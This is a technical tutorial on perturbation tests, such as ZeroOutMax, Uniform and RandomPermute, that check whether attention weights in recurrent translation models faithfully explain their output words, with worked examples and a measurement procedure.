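# Perturbation tests of whether sequence models rely on their source context

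## How a translation model draws on its source sentence

In a perturbation test, researchers disturb the information that reaches a trained model's prediction from its input, leave everything else unchanged, and check whether the prediction changes. They use these tests on models that turn one text into another, including translation models, summarisers, and language models that answer questions from an accompanying document. The output of these models should depend on a particular input, the *source*, and the tests check whether a given output word does.

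In *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019) applied the idea to machine translation. As far as they knew, nobody had yet asked how well a translation model's output is explained by its attention weights, the numbers that govern how much each source position contributes. They published two further papers on the subject, in 2020 and 2021. Their 2019 paper used recurrent networks, which Transformers have since replaced in most applications. Recurrent networks are easier to start with because they produce one set of attention weights for each output word, while a Transformer produces many.

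### Source states, attention weights and the context vector

The model has an encoder, which processes the source sentence, and a decoder, which then produces the translation one word at a time. Both are recurrent neural networks, which move through a sequence step by step and carry forward a vector that serves as a running summary.

The encoder passes over the source sentence twice, once from left to right and once from right to left. For each position i, it produces two vectors, one summarising the words up to and including word i and the other summarising the words from word i to the end. Joined together, these vectors form the *source state* h_i, so a sentence of m words yields m source states. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014), which introduced attention to translation, describes each state as holding information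 about the whole sentence, with a strong focus on the words around position i.

Earlier systems gave the decoder a single fixed-length vector for the whole source sentence. Bahdanau and colleagues kept all the source states and gave the decoder a different mixture of them for each output word. With training sentences of up to 50 words, this raised their English-French system's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human reference translations, from 17.82 to 26.75. In one of their examples, the older kind of system went wrong partway through a long sentence about a doctor's right to admit patients. It translated "based on his status as a health care worker at a hospital" into a French phrase meaning "according to his state of health", which is good French and plausible in a sentence about hospitals but isn't what the source says.

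The mixture comes about as follows. When the decoder is about to produce output word t, it has a state of its own, s_t. A scoring function compares s_t with each source state in turn. Moradi and colleagues use the "general" function of Luong, Pham and Manning (2015), in *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation*, which places a matrix W_a, learned in training, between the two vectors:

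a(s_t, h_i) = s_tᵀ W_a h_i

The result is a single number. A softmax function turns the m scores into *attention weights*, positive numbers that add up to 1:

α_ti = exp(a(s_t, h_i)) / Σ_j exp(a(s_t, h_j))

Suppose a source sentence has three words and the scores are 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The *context vector* is the sum of the source states, each multiplied by its weight:

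c_t = Σ_i α_ti h_i

With three words, that is 0.67 h_1 + 0.24 h_2 + 0.09 h_3. The prediction then uses the context vector together with the decoder state:

p(y_t | y_<t, x) = softmax(g(s_t, c_t))

Here x is the source sentence, y_<t is the sequence of output words so far, and g is a function that gives each word in the vocabulary a score (50,000 words in Moradi and colleagues' models). In Luong and colleagues' version, g joins the two vectors, multiplies the joined vector by a matrix, squashes each entry into the range from −1 to 1, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The softmax again turns the scores into probabilities, and in the simplest case the model outputs the most probable word.

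Attention weights are easy to plot as a heatmap, with source words along one side and output words along the other, and people soon began to read these heatmaps as explanations. Bahdanau and colleagues took α_ti to reflect the importance of the source state h_i in producing the next word. Their heatmaps look sensible. When the system translated "European Economic Area" into French, where the word for "area" comes first, the large weights jumped ahead to "Area" and then moved back one word at a time. But α_ti is strictly the share of h_i in a sum, and it doesn't measure how much that sum mattered to the output word.

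### What a word can rest on

The separate question arises because of s_t, the other input to the prediction. The decoder updates it at every step:

s_t = f(y_{t−1}, s_{t−1}, c_{t−1})

s_t carries information from the *target prefix* (the output words already produced) and from the earlier context vectors. An output word can depend on the source, the target prefix, or both. Some of the source information also comes through s_t, and the attention weights of step t don't affect that part.

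Tu, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Context Gates for Neural Machine Translation*, showed how the source sentence and the target prefix each contribute to a translation by reducing the influence of one at a time. One of their Chinese sentences puts the high-tech exports of Guangdong province in the first two months of the year at 3.76 billion dollars. The unmodified system already left out Guangdong and failed to translate the number correctly. When they halved the contribution of the source, the output became a short headline saying that Guangdong's exports "hit 58 billion dollars", which omitted the two months and gave a figure with no basis in the Chinese. When they instead halved the contribution of the target prefix, the system repeated "the export of" up to the length limit. In a manual evaluation of 200 sentences, reducing the source's contribution likewise made translations more fluent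 but less adequate, meaning that they conveyed less of what the original says.

Whether the source sentence or the preceding target words matter more depends on the word being predicted. *Function words* (the, of, is) have a mainly grammatical role, and *content words* (planet, accessible) carry lexical meaning. Grammar often leaves only one likely candidate for a function word. In an example from Tu and colleagues, the word after "is fond" is almost certainly "of", whatever the source sentence is about. Many words could follow "she is fond of", such as "cheese" or "Schubert", and only the source can determine which is right. A case study in *Learning to Refine Source Representations for Neural Machine Translation* (2018) is consistent with this. The system had a gate that regulated how much of the source each step used. The gate nearly closed for the prepositions "on" and "of", but it let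 through the relevant Chinese words for "seeks".

In *Measuring and Improving Faithfulness of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2021) disturbed the attention weights in German-English translation and found that 84% of numerals changed, against 63% of nouns, 47% of verbs, 30% of adpositions (in, on, of) and 13% of particles. These rates seem to fall gradually rather than divide the parts of speech into two classes. Content words change less often when they belong to a fixed phrase. In the 2019 experiments of Moradi and colleagues, "states" stayed the same under at least one disturbance in 73% of its 30 occurrences, presumably because "united" usually came before it.

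The prefix alone is not enough, even for function words. When Moradi and colleagues set every attention weight to zero, which left the context vector empty, only 9% of function words survived, all of them commas. No content words survived. Some of this drop may occur because the model was never trained with an empty context vector, but the result fits the view that function words still need at least a rough representation of the source.

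### The "century" example

A Czech sentence in a 2021 paper by Moradi and colleagues illustrates the problem with heatmaps. Their model translates "je to moorův zákon za posledních sto let" as "it's moore's law for the last century". "Sto" means "hundred" and "let" means "years". When the model produces "century", its attention is on "sto". The model still produced "century" after the researchers changed the attention weights so that "sto" received none, although anyone looking at the original heatmap would conclude that the word came from "sto".

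The equations allow at least three explanations for this result. The states of the neighbouring words, "posledních" and "let", also contain information about "sto". The decoder state may have picked up the same information from an earlier context vector. The prefix "for the last" also makes a span of time more likely, though "century" would still have to score higher than "decade" and "year". The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, but it does undermine the simple reading of the heatmap, in which "century" depended on the weight that "sto" had at that step.

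In a German example from 2019, Moradi and colleagues removed all the attention weight from "verfügbar" ("available") and gave the largest weight to "alle" ("everyone"). The model still produced the word "accessible". They argue from such pairs that contradictory justifications should not exist for the same decision. If two heatmaps highlight different source words and the model produces the same output with either, the original heatmap is a poor justification for that output.

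### Two meanings of "faithful"

Moradi and colleagues call the attention on "sto" unfaithful. The word needs care, because researchers use it both of explanations and of output.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. Attention weights meet that standard when the prediction depended on the source positions with the large weights. Tu and colleagues use the word differently when they define adequacy, applying it to a translation that is faithful to its original. Output that the source does not support is called *hallucination*. In the perturbation tests, an *unfaithful prediction* is instead a word that did not depend on the attended source in the way the attention weights suggest.

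A translation model's prediction can be correct but unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't depend on the source words the model attends to. For example, a model might translate the French opening "Il était une fois une reine" as "Once upon a time there was a queen", with nearly all the attention weight on "fois" when it predicts "time". If an experimenter removes that weight, the model still predicts "time", because hardly any other English word follows "once upon a". The attention heatmap was therefore misleading about where "time" came from.

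For example, a model might translate the German sentence "Sie saß auf der Bank" ("she sat on the bench") as "she sat on the bank", with most of the weight on "Bank" when predicting the last word. If the experimenter removes that weight and the last word changes to "chair", the prediction depended on the source word, as the weights suggested, even though it was wrong. Counting unfaithful predictions would miss this error, so it is a poor way to count translation errors.

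### Conditions for measuring faithfulness

Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2020) acknowledge in *Training with Adversaries to Improve Faithfulness of Attention in Neural Machine Translation* that there is no agreed formal definition of a faithful explanation. They set out four ground rules from Jacovi and Goldberg.

First, the measure must be explicit. Jacovi and Goldberg take this to mean stating whether one is evaluating faithfulness or *plausibility*, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. Moradi and colleagues take it to require something measurable. Confusing faithfulness with plausibility can do harm. In Jacovi and Goldberg's example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case.

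Human judgement cannot establish whether an explanation matches a model's workings. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who could tell would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Showing that users do better with explanations than without them does not establish it either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the highlighted words more convincing than the punctuation and so make better decisions, but they would learn nothing from the highlights about how the model reached its answer.

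Gold labels, the correct answers provided by human annotators, also can't be used to judge an explanation of a model. For attention in translation, the obvious gold labels are hand-made word alignments, which link each output word to the source word it translates. But an alignment records what a person thinks the model should have used, and an explanation has to cover the model's mistakes as well as its successes. Ghader and Monz (2017), in *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?*, compared attention weights with manual alignments for 508 German-English sentence pairs. By their measure, the mismatch was almost twice as large for verbs as for nouns, yet their system predicted verbs better than nouns. Translating a verb seems to take information from other parts of the sentence, and scoring attention against the alignments would penalize it for supplying that information.

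Finally, faithfulness is a matter of degree. An explanation only approximates what the model did, so it will always be wrong for some input, and a single counterexample is weak evidence against it. Jacovi and Goldberg call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given kind of input. They also want evidence that methods reputed to be interpretable by design, such as attention, are faithful. Moradi and colleagues measure faithfulness as the share of output words that change under the tests, and "century" is one of the words counted.

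These perturbation tests grew out of text classification, where researchers erased the part of a document that an explanation marked as most relevant and expected the classifier's decision to change. Other researchers manipulated the attention weights instead of the document. They include Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, and Jain and Wallace (2019), who shuffled the weights in *Attention is not Explanation*.

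## Setting up the test: what to perturb, at which step, and what to record

Erasing a word from the source and shuffling attention weights are both perturbation tests, but they interfere with the model at different points and can give different results for the same output word. Before running a test, an experimenter has to choose where to interfere, at which output steps, and what counts as a change.

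### Where to interfere

In a recurrent translation model, information passes from the source text to the source states, then to the attention scores, the attention weights, the context vector and the prediction. A change at one point affects everything the model computes afterwards.

| Point of change | What the change reaches | What stays as it was |
|---|---|---|
| Source text | Source states, decoder states, scores, weights and context vector | The target prefix, if the experimenter keeps it |
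| Source states, at one step | Context vector, plus scores and weights if the model recomputes them | Source text and decoder state s_t |
| Attention scores | All the weights, through the softmax, and the context vector | Source states and s_t |
| Attention weights | Context vector | Source states, scores and s_t |
| Context vector | The prediction | Everything else at that step |

In the Czech sentence, "sto" ("hundred") had most of the attention weight when the model produced "century". Deleting "sto" from the text would also change the encoder states of the neighbouring words. A different output word would show that the model needed "sto" somewhere, but not that it needed the attention on "sto" at that step. Removing only the attention weight leaves all the encoder states intact, so it tests the heatmap more directly.

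Serrano and Smith intervened at the attention layer to separate its effects from those of the encoder. They regard this test as the lowest standard attention might be expected to meet, because it tests only whether the weights indicate which encoder states matter. The encoder may already have mixed information from several words into each state.

*Attention is not Explanation* shows that, in text classification, deleting words and reading attention weights can give very different rankings of word importance. The researchers deleted each input word in turn, ranked the words by how much the output changed, and compared this ranking with the ranking by attention weight. They used a correlation that is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. With a recurrent encoder, the average correlation was about 0.3 for film reviews and between 0.05 and 0.14 for newsgroup posts about hockey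 and baseball. With a simple encoder that processed each word separately, it was about 0.375 higher on average. The researchers suspected that the recurrent encoder caused the low correlations, because each attention weight applies to a state that any word in the text may have influenced, even though a heatmap displays the weight over one word.

Whether the experimenter perturbs the scores or the weights affects the size of the context vector. Suppose the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the experimenter wants to remove the first position. Setting its score to minus infinity before the softmax gives the other two positions weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Setting its weight to zero after the softmax leaves them at 0.24 and 0.09, which add up to 0.33. The second method therefore produces a context vector that points in the same direction as the first but is about a third as long.

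Moradi and colleagues changed the score in their 2019 experiments, but in 2021 they defined the same test as setting the weight to zero, so anyone reproducing it has to decide whether to rescale the remaining weights. Serrano and Smith rescaled them because they were concerned that shrinking the vector towards zero, in a way that never occurred in training, would make the model's behaviour unrepresentative.

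An experimenter can also replace the context vector directly. In one of their 2019 variants, Moradi and colleagues used the encoder's final state as the context vector, which is equivalent to giving the last position all the weight. In training, every context vector is an average of the source states, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. An arbitrary replacement vector need not be such an average, so it is more likely to be *off-distribution input*, meaning a vector unlike any in training. The model's behaviour on such a vector may be arbitrary.

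### Why shuffling the source states can do nothing

To break the link between the weights and the states, an experimenter could shuffle either of them. The two are equivalent as long as the weights stay fixed. Let π be a shuffle that puts the state h_π(i) at position i. The new context vector is

c′_t = Σ_i α_t,i h_π(i)

Now write j for π(i), so that i is π⁻¹(j), where π⁻¹ is the shuffle that undoes π. The same sum becomes

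c′_t = Σ_j α_t,π⁻¹(j) h_j

Shuffling the states by π gives the same context vector as keeping the states in their original order and shuffling the weights by π⁻¹.

Suppose the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the shuffle puts h_2 first, h_3 second and h_1 third. The context vector changes from 0.67 h_1 + 0.24 h_2 + 0.09 h_3 to 0.67 h_2 + 0.24 h_3 + 0.09 h_1. The largest weight now goes to h_2, as the experimenter intended.

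The result is different if the model recomputes its attention after the shuffle. The scoring function compares s_t with one state at a time, so each state gets the same score wherever it stands. If the original scores were 2, 1 and 0, the scores by position are now 1, 0 and 2. The softmax divides by a sum over all positions, which doesn't depend on their order, so the new weights are 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67. The context vector is 0.24 h_2 + 0.09 h_3 + 0.67 h_1, exactly what it was before. In general, the recomputed weight at position i is α_t,π(i), and

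c′_t = Σ_i α_t,π(i) h_π(i) = Σ_j α_t,j h_j = c_t

This mistake is easy to make in code. Shuffling the encoder's output takes one line, and the attention layer then recomputes the weights as usual. Every output word stays the same, so the experimenter may conclude that the model ignores its source, when the test did nothing. *Attention is not Explanation* avoids the problem by shuffling the weights, with a note in the code that the states do not change. A simple safeguard is to compare the context vectors before and after the perturbation, since the test is invalid if they are identical apart from rounding.

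The cancellation depends on attention by content, where the score depends on what a state contains and not on where it is. All three content-based scoring functions in the paper by Luong and colleagues have this property. But they also tried a location-based function, which computes the weights from the decoder state alone:

α_t = softmax(W_a s_t)

Here the first position gets the same weight whichever state occupies it. Shuffling the states changes the context vector even if the attention is recomputed, because the weights stay the same at each position.

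Their "local" attention weights source states by both content and position. At each step the model predicts a source position p_t and considers only the states within 10 positions of it. It then multiplies each content-based weight by exp(−(i − p_t)² / 2σ²), with σ equal to 5. A state at p_t keeps its full weight, a state five positions away keeps 61% of it, and a state ten positions away keeps 14%. The model predicts p_t from the decoder state and the length of the source, so p_t doesn't change when the states are shuffled. A state that the shuffle moves away from p_t loses weight, and one that it moves outside the window is ignored.

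Positional information inside the states does not have this effect. A recurrent encoder's states contain traces of word order, but those traces move with the states, and so do the recomputed weights. Shuffling the source words before encoding differs from shuffling the states, because the encoder then reads a new sentence and produces new states.

### One output step or all of them

In 2019, Moradi and colleagues perturbed the attention for each output word "separately and in isolation". To test "century", the experimenter first lets the model produce "it's moore's law for the last" as normal, then replaces the context vector for the next step only and records which word comes out. The experimenter then restores the original context vector, and the model continues from "century" even if the perturbed prediction was "decade", so the change can't affect any later word. Each test takes little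 compute because it needs only one more pass through the function g, which turns s_t and c_t into a prediction.

The effect of replacing the context vector c_t depends on whether the model computes it before or after the decoder state s_t. The models of Moradi and colleagues compute s_t first, so changing c_t does not affect s_t. The model of Bahdanau and colleagues computes the attention weights from the previous decoder state, then uses the new context vector to compute the current state, so replacing the context vector changes both inputs to the prediction. To run the narrower test on this model, an experimenter has to keep the original decoder state and replace only the copy of the context vector that goes directly to g. Otherwise, scores from the two kinds of model aren't directly comparable.

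When only one step is perturbed, source information can still reach the predicted word by other routes. One is the decoder state s_t, which carries information from earlier context vectors. Luong and colleagues deliberately strengthened this route by feeding the vector used for each prediction into the next step, to give the decoder information about its earlier attention choices. This raised the BLEU score of one of their English-German systems from 16.8 to 18.1. Decoders of this kind usually also take their initial state from the encoder, so they have some source information from the start.

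Suppose a model translates the German phrase "die Vereinigten Staaten" as "the united states". When it produces "united", it attends mainly to "Vereinigten". The encoder state for "Vereinigten" probably also contains some information about "Staaten", which can pass into the decoder state. At the next step, the experimenter removes the attention on "Staaten", but the model can still use the decoder state and attend to "Vereinigten". If it still produces "states", that word did not depend on attention to "Staaten" at that step, but it may well have depended on information about "Staaten" from these other sources.

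The decoder state is probably not enough by itself, though. Moradi and colleagues left it intact when they emptied the context vector, and still lost every content word. Content words that survive the milder tests may therefore still need source states at the current step, even if they don't need the most attended one.

An experimenter can close the route through the decoder state by perturbing every step, in one of two ways. One is to keep the original prefix, so that the model continues from its original words while its decoder state accumulates the effects of the perturbed context vectors. Each output word then still has a counterpart in the original translation. The other is to let the model continue from whatever it now produces. This shows what a model with damaged attention would write, but word-by-word comparison soon fails. For example, if "last" becomes "past", the model might go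 on to write "past hundred years". "Century" would then have disappeared because of the new prefix and phrasing, so the experimenter would learn little about the attention weights at the step where it originally appeared.

Both versions also take the model further from its normal operation with each step. If a word stays the same under perturbation at every step, that is stronger evidence that the model did not need its normal attention. A changed word is harder to interpret, because the cause could be the missing source information or a decoder state unlike any that occurred in training. The single-step test is narrower and checks whether the model needed these weights to produce this word, given the information already in the decoder.

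### What to record

The simplest thing to record is whether the most probable word changes. Moradi and colleagues count these changes, which correspond to what a reader of the translation would notice. A second option is to record how much the original word's probability, or the logarithm of that probability, falls. The logarithm measures relative change, so a fall from 0.90 to 0.45 counts the same as a fall from 0.10 to 0.05.

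The third option is a divergence, which compares the whole distribution over output words before the perturbation, p, with the distribution afterwards, q. The experiments in *Attention is not Explanation* use the total variation distance:

TVD(p, q) = ½ Σ_w |p(w) − q(w)|

It runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no word in common. Serrano and Smith use the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares both distributions with their average m:

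JS(p, q) = ½ Σ_w p(w) ln(p(w)/m(w)) + ½ Σ_w q(w) ln(q(w)/m(w))

Its maximum is ln 2, about 0.69. These measures can disagree, as in this example with invented probabilities for a three-word vocabulary. The original output is "century" in every row.

| Situation | "century" | "decade" | "year" | Top word | Fall for "century" | TVD | JS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near tie | 0.45 → 0.43 | 0.43 → 0.45 | 0.12 → 0.12 | changes | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
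| Confident prediction | 0.95 → 0.50 | 0.04 → 0.30 | 0.01 → 0.20 | stays | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| Alternatives trade places | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.45 → 0.05 | 0.05 → 0.45 | stays | 0 | 0.40 | 0.18 |

In the near tie, the perturbation barely changed the probabilities, but it changed the predicted word. The confident prediction lost nearly half its probability but remained the most likely word. When the alternatives switched order, the first two measures showed no change, and the two divergences gave opposite answers on whether this change was larger than the one to the confident prediction.

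A perturbation can replace the predicted word only if it shifts the output distribution by a total variation distance of at least half the word's probability lead over the runner-up. In the confident prediction, "century" led by 0.91, so no perturbation with a distance below 0.455 could have replaced it. A word that the model is nearly certain of can therefore count as preserved even when the perturbation affected it strongly.

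Serrano and Smith recorded both changed decisions and divergences in their text classifiers. They removed the most attended state and, in a separate run, a random one. In 84% to 90% of documents, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the class predicted by the recurrent version of their main model. Changed decisions therefore could not distinguish the two states in most documents. The divergence was larger for the most attended state in the vast majority of cases, though often only slightly.

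Divergences are harder to interpret when the vocabulary is large. *Attention is not Explanation* treated a total variation distance of up to 0.01 as negligible in text classification but allowed 0.05 in question answering, because tiny differences add up over the larger number of possible outputs. In a translation model with 50,000 words, an average shift of two millionths in each word's probability already gives a distance of 0.05. It makes sense to record the top word and the original word's probability as well, since neither requires extra work.

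### The faithfulness score

Moradi and colleagues turn the count of changed words into a faithfulness score for a model M:

F(M) = (number of output words that change under the tests) / (number of output words)

In their terminology, a word "passes" a test when it changes, whereas in most robustness tests a system passes by giving the same answer. F(M) is 1 if every word changes and 0 if none does.

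When several tests are used, a word counts as faithful only if it changes under all of them, for example under ZeroOutMax (removing the most attended position), Uniform (equal weights) and RandomPermute (shuffled weights). Adding a test can therefore lower F(M) but never raise it. For content words in the German-English model, the score was at least 81% on each test alone and 76% on all three together.

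The combined score can't be calculated from the individual scores, so an experimenter has to record the result for each word under each perturbation. If 80 of 100 words change under ZeroOutMax and 90 change under Uniform, the number that change under both could be anywhere from 70 to 80.

The 2019 paper reported the share of words preserved by at least one test, which is 1 minus the faithfulness score F(M), so a preserved share of 68% corresponds to a faithfulness score of 32%. Moradi and colleagues noted that the true preserved share could be higher because they had tried only a few of the possible sets of weights. F(M) is therefore an upper limit on the share of words that would change under every possible set of weights with a different top position.

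F(M) also depends on which words the model produces. In the German-English output, 68% of the words were function words, which scored 32% on the three tests together, while content words scored 76%. The overall score comes to about 46%, and the same model would score lower on a text with more function words. Moradi and colleagues also count the end-of-sentence marker as a function word. This lowers the score, because the marker accounted for about one function word in 14 in 2019 and almost always stayed unchanged. Results are easier to compare when experimenters report the two classes separately and say how they treated the marker.

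### A procedure

For a recurrent model that computes s_t before c_t, the single-step version goes as follows.

1. Translate the sentence normally. For each output step, store the decoder state s_t, the attention weights, the context vector c_t, the output distribution and the output word. Store the source states once. Skip sentences with a single source position, since there is nothing to redistribute.
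2. Check that the stored output word was the most probable one at its step. It may not be if the system used beam search, which keeps several partial translations and picks the best as a whole. In that case, use the most probable word as the reference.
3. Apply one test to the attention weights of this step. Software that processes sentences in batches pads the shorter ones with dummy positions, so restrict the test to real source positions. Make sure the new weights add up to 1.
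4. Compute the new context vector from the stored source states, without recomputing the attention. Check that it differs from c_t.
5. Pass s_t and the new context vector through g and the softmax. Record the top word, the probability of the reference word and, if wanted, a divergence from the original distribution.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for the other tests, starting each time from the original weights. Then move to the next output word, keeping the original prefix.
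7. Count a word as faithful if the top word changed under every test. Divide by the number of words tested, separately for content words and function words.

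## The perturbations step by step

In the single-step procedure, the tests differ only in the attention weights that the experimenter substitutes. Moradi and colleagues wanted weights that would contradict the original heatmap. If m_t is the source position with the largest weight at step t, the substitute weights α′_t should have their largest value somewhere else:

argmax_i α′_t,i ≠ m_t

Here argmax_i means the position i with the largest value. Trying every possible set of weights would be intractable and, in their view, not very informative, so they chose three perturbations: ZeroOutMax, Uniform and RandomPermute.

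A source sentence of three words is enough to show how these work. Let the source states have two entries each, instead of the 500 in the real models:

h_1 = (1, 0), h_2 = (0, 1), h_3 = (1, 1)

With attention weights of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, the context vector is

c_t = 0.1 (1, 0) + 0.7 (0, 1) + 0.2 (1, 1) = (0.3, 0.9)

The second position has the most weight, so a heatmap would suggest that the output word came from the second source word.

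### ZeroOutMax

ZeroOutMax removes the top position. To see what remains, it helps to split the context vector in two. Write α_max for the largest weight, h_max for the state that receives it, and r for the weighted average of all the other states:

c_t = α_max h_max + (1 − α_max) r

In the example, r = (0.1 h_1 + 0.2 h_3) / 0.3 = (1, 0.67).

The 2019 version of the test sets the top position's score to minus infinity. The exponential of that score is 0, so every other weight grows by the same factor:

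α′_ti = α_ti / (1 − α_max)

The weights become 0.33, 0 and 0.67, and the new context vector is r itself, (1, 0.67).

The later definition, which Moradi and colleagues first gave in 2020, sets the top weight to 0 and does not mention rescaling. Taken literally, it leaves the weights at 0.1, 0 and 0.2, so the new context vector is (1 − α_max) r, or (0.3, 0.2).

The two versions differ more when attention is more concentrated. Suppose the weights are 0.99, 0.008 and 0.002, and the largest is removed. Without rescaling, the context vector is only 1% of r, the rescaled vector, so it carries almost nothing from the source to the prediction. With rescaling, the remaining weights become 0.8 and 0.2, so most of the attention goes to a position whose original weight was only 0.008.

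In code, the rescaled and unrescaled versions differ only in where one line goes. Moradi and colleagues built their models with OpenNMT, an open-source translation toolkit. A later version of its attention layer appears in OpenNMT's *Source code for onmt.modules.global_attention*. This layer sets the scores of padding positions to minus infinity, applies the softmax, and then multiplies the weights by the source states, with no rescaling after the softmax. Masking the top position in the same way as padding gives the rescaled test, while changing its weight after the softmax gives the unrescaled test. Neither the code nor the published results establish which version produced those results. In 2019, 15% of German-English content words survived ZeroOutMax, while the 2021 figures imply 19%. Either a different formula or a newly trained model could explain the increase.

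Besides the argument Serrano and Smith gave for rescaling, there is another good one. If all of a sentence's source states are identical, it can't matter which of them the model attends to, so a test of the attention weights should have no effect. The rescaled test has none, because r equals h_max and the context vector stays the same. The unrescaled test still shortens the context vector, and any resulting change in the output word has nothing to do with which position had the most weight.

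Editing the scores is also the safer way to rescale. If α_max is so close to 1 that it rounds to 1, then 1 − α_max is 0 and the division fails. Dividing by the sum of the remaining weights usually avoids this.

However, the rescaling formula holds only for softmax. OpenNMT also offers sparsemax, which can give some positions a weight of exactly 0. Sparsemax subtracts the same threshold from every score and replaces negative results with 0, choosing the threshold so that the weights add up to 1. Scores of 0.8, 0.3 and 0 give weights of 0.75, 0.25 and 0. If the experimenter removes the first score and reapplies sparsemax, the second position's weight rises to 0.65 and the third's rises from 0 to 0.35. Setting the first weight to 0 and rescaling would give the second position a weight of 1 and leave the third at 0.

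With the softmax, the rescaled test moves the context vector by

c′_t − c_t = α_max (r − h_max)

The shift is therefore small when the top weight is low or when r is close to h_max. The top weight is often low when attention is spread over a long sentence. If it is 0.06, the context vector moves by only 6% of the distance from h_max to r. The vectors r and h_max may be close because, for example, neighbouring source states contain much the same information. In either case, the output word may stay the same simply because the test barely changed the context vector.

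An experimenter can make the test stronger by removing several positions. In text classification, Serrano and Smith removed states in descending order of attention weight, rescaling the remaining weights, until the predicted class changed. The number removed indicates how many of the top-ranked states the model's decision depends on. The same method suits translation, where people sometimes explain an output word by the few most attended words together.

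### Uniform

Uniform gives each of the m source positions a weight of 1/m, so that the context vector becomes the plain average of the source states:

c′_t = (1/m) Σ_i h_i

In the example, this is (0.67, 0.67). Moradi and colleagues describe the purpose as confusing the model about which part of the input matters most. The test removes the ranking of the positions but keeps every position. Equal weights don't strictly satisfy the condition that the top position should move, since there is no longer a single top position, but they still contradict a heatmap that singles out one source word.

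The weight that the top state keeps under Uniform depends on the length of the sentence. It falls from 0.7 to 0.33 in the example, but would fall to 0.05 in a sentence of 20 words. For long sentences with concentrated attention, Uniform therefore comes close to removing the top position as well.

The Uniform formula does not depend on the output step, so if an experimenter tests every word of a translation with it, each prediction uses the same context vector and only the decoder state varies. If the model still predicts the same word, it did not need to select particular source positions at that step. An average of the whole source sentence and the decoder state were enough.

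Uniform hardly changes the context vector when the original weights are already nearly equal. With weights of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, the original context vector would be (0.67, 0.66), and Uniform would change each entry by less than 0.01. The output word would almost certainly stay the same, but that would not contradict any explanation, because the original heatmap did not highlight any particular source word.

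It is easy to spot such steps with the normalised entropy, which Moradi and colleagues used in 2021 to compare how concentrated the attention of different models was:

NormEnt(α_t) = − Σ_i α_ti log α_ti / log m

The normalized entropy is 0 when one position has all the weight and 1 when all positions have the same weight. Dividing by log m makes sentences of different lengths comparable. The weights of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 have a normalized entropy of 0.73, and the nearly equal weights have one above 0.99. An experimenter could report the Uniform results separately for steps where the entropy exceeds some threshold, or record the distance between the old and new context vectors, which also detects cases where the states resemble one another.

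### RandomPermute

RandomPermute keeps the weights but assigns them to different positions at random, on condition that the largest weight moves. One permitted shuffle in the example is (0.7, 0.1, 0.2), which gives

c′_t = 0.7 (1, 0) + 0.1 (0, 1) + 0.2 (1, 1) = (0.9, 0.3)

The new heatmap is as sharp as the original but highlights the wrong word. The test removes the match between weights and states. Unlike ZeroOutMax, it leaves some weight, here 0.1, on the original top state.

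Shuffling leaves the weights as concentrated as before, so one more or less arbitrary state now dominates the context vector. Moradi and colleagues regard this as misleading noise that can change the prediction, and note that ZeroOutMax and Uniform don't have this bias towards a random state. A shuffle can therefore both take weight away from the state that the model attended to and supply strong evidence for some other source word, and either effect could be responsible if the output changes.

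The outcome also depends on the draw. A sentence of three words has six possible orders of the weights, and four of them move the largest weight:

| Shuffled weights | New context vector |
|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) | (0.9, 0.3) |
| (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | (0.8, 0.3) |
| (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) | (0.8, 0.9) |
| (0.2, 0.1, 0.7) | (0.9, 0.8) |

The third of these shuffles leaves the second entry at 0.9 because h_2 and h_3 have the same second entry. For a sentence of ten words with distinct weights, more than three million shuffles move the top weight, so a single shuffle tests only a tiny fraction of them. In their later papers, Moradi and colleagues shuffled repeatedly until the output changed, so a word is less likely to come through the test unchanged.

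The shuffle must move the largest weight, so the experimenter draws again whenever that weight stays in place. An unrestricted shuffle of m weights leaves it in place with probability 1/m. In a three-word sentence, this would happen in a third of shuffles, and a preserved word would then not contradict the heatmap.

Even a permitted shuffle may barely change the context vector. Like Uniform, it has little effect when the weights are nearly equal, but the same can happen with sharper weights. If the weights are 0.45, 0.44 and 0.11, and the shuffle swaps the first two, each of those two states' weights changes by only 0.01. The shuffle meets the condition because the top position has moved, but the new heatmap looks the same as the old one.

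### How the prefix and the rescaling affect the result

So far the example has no output words. Suppose the model chooses between two, A and B. Word A's score is the second entry of the context vector plus a bonus b, which stands for the support that A gets from the target prefix. Word B's score is the first entry of the context vector:

score(A) = c_2 + b

score(B) = c_1

A real model's scoring function is more complicated, but it also combines contributions from the context vector and the decoder state. Without perturbation, A scores 0.9 + b and B scores 0.3, so the model outputs A for both bonuses in the table below.

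| Test | Context vector | A survives if b is above | Output if b = 0.2 | Output if b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroOutMax, rescaled | (1, 0.67) | 0.33 | B | A |
| ZeroOutMax, not rescaled | (0.3, 0.2) | 0.1 | A | A |
| Uniform | (0.67, 0.67) | 0 | A | A |
| RandomPermute, (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) | (0.9, 0.3) | 0.6 | B | B |

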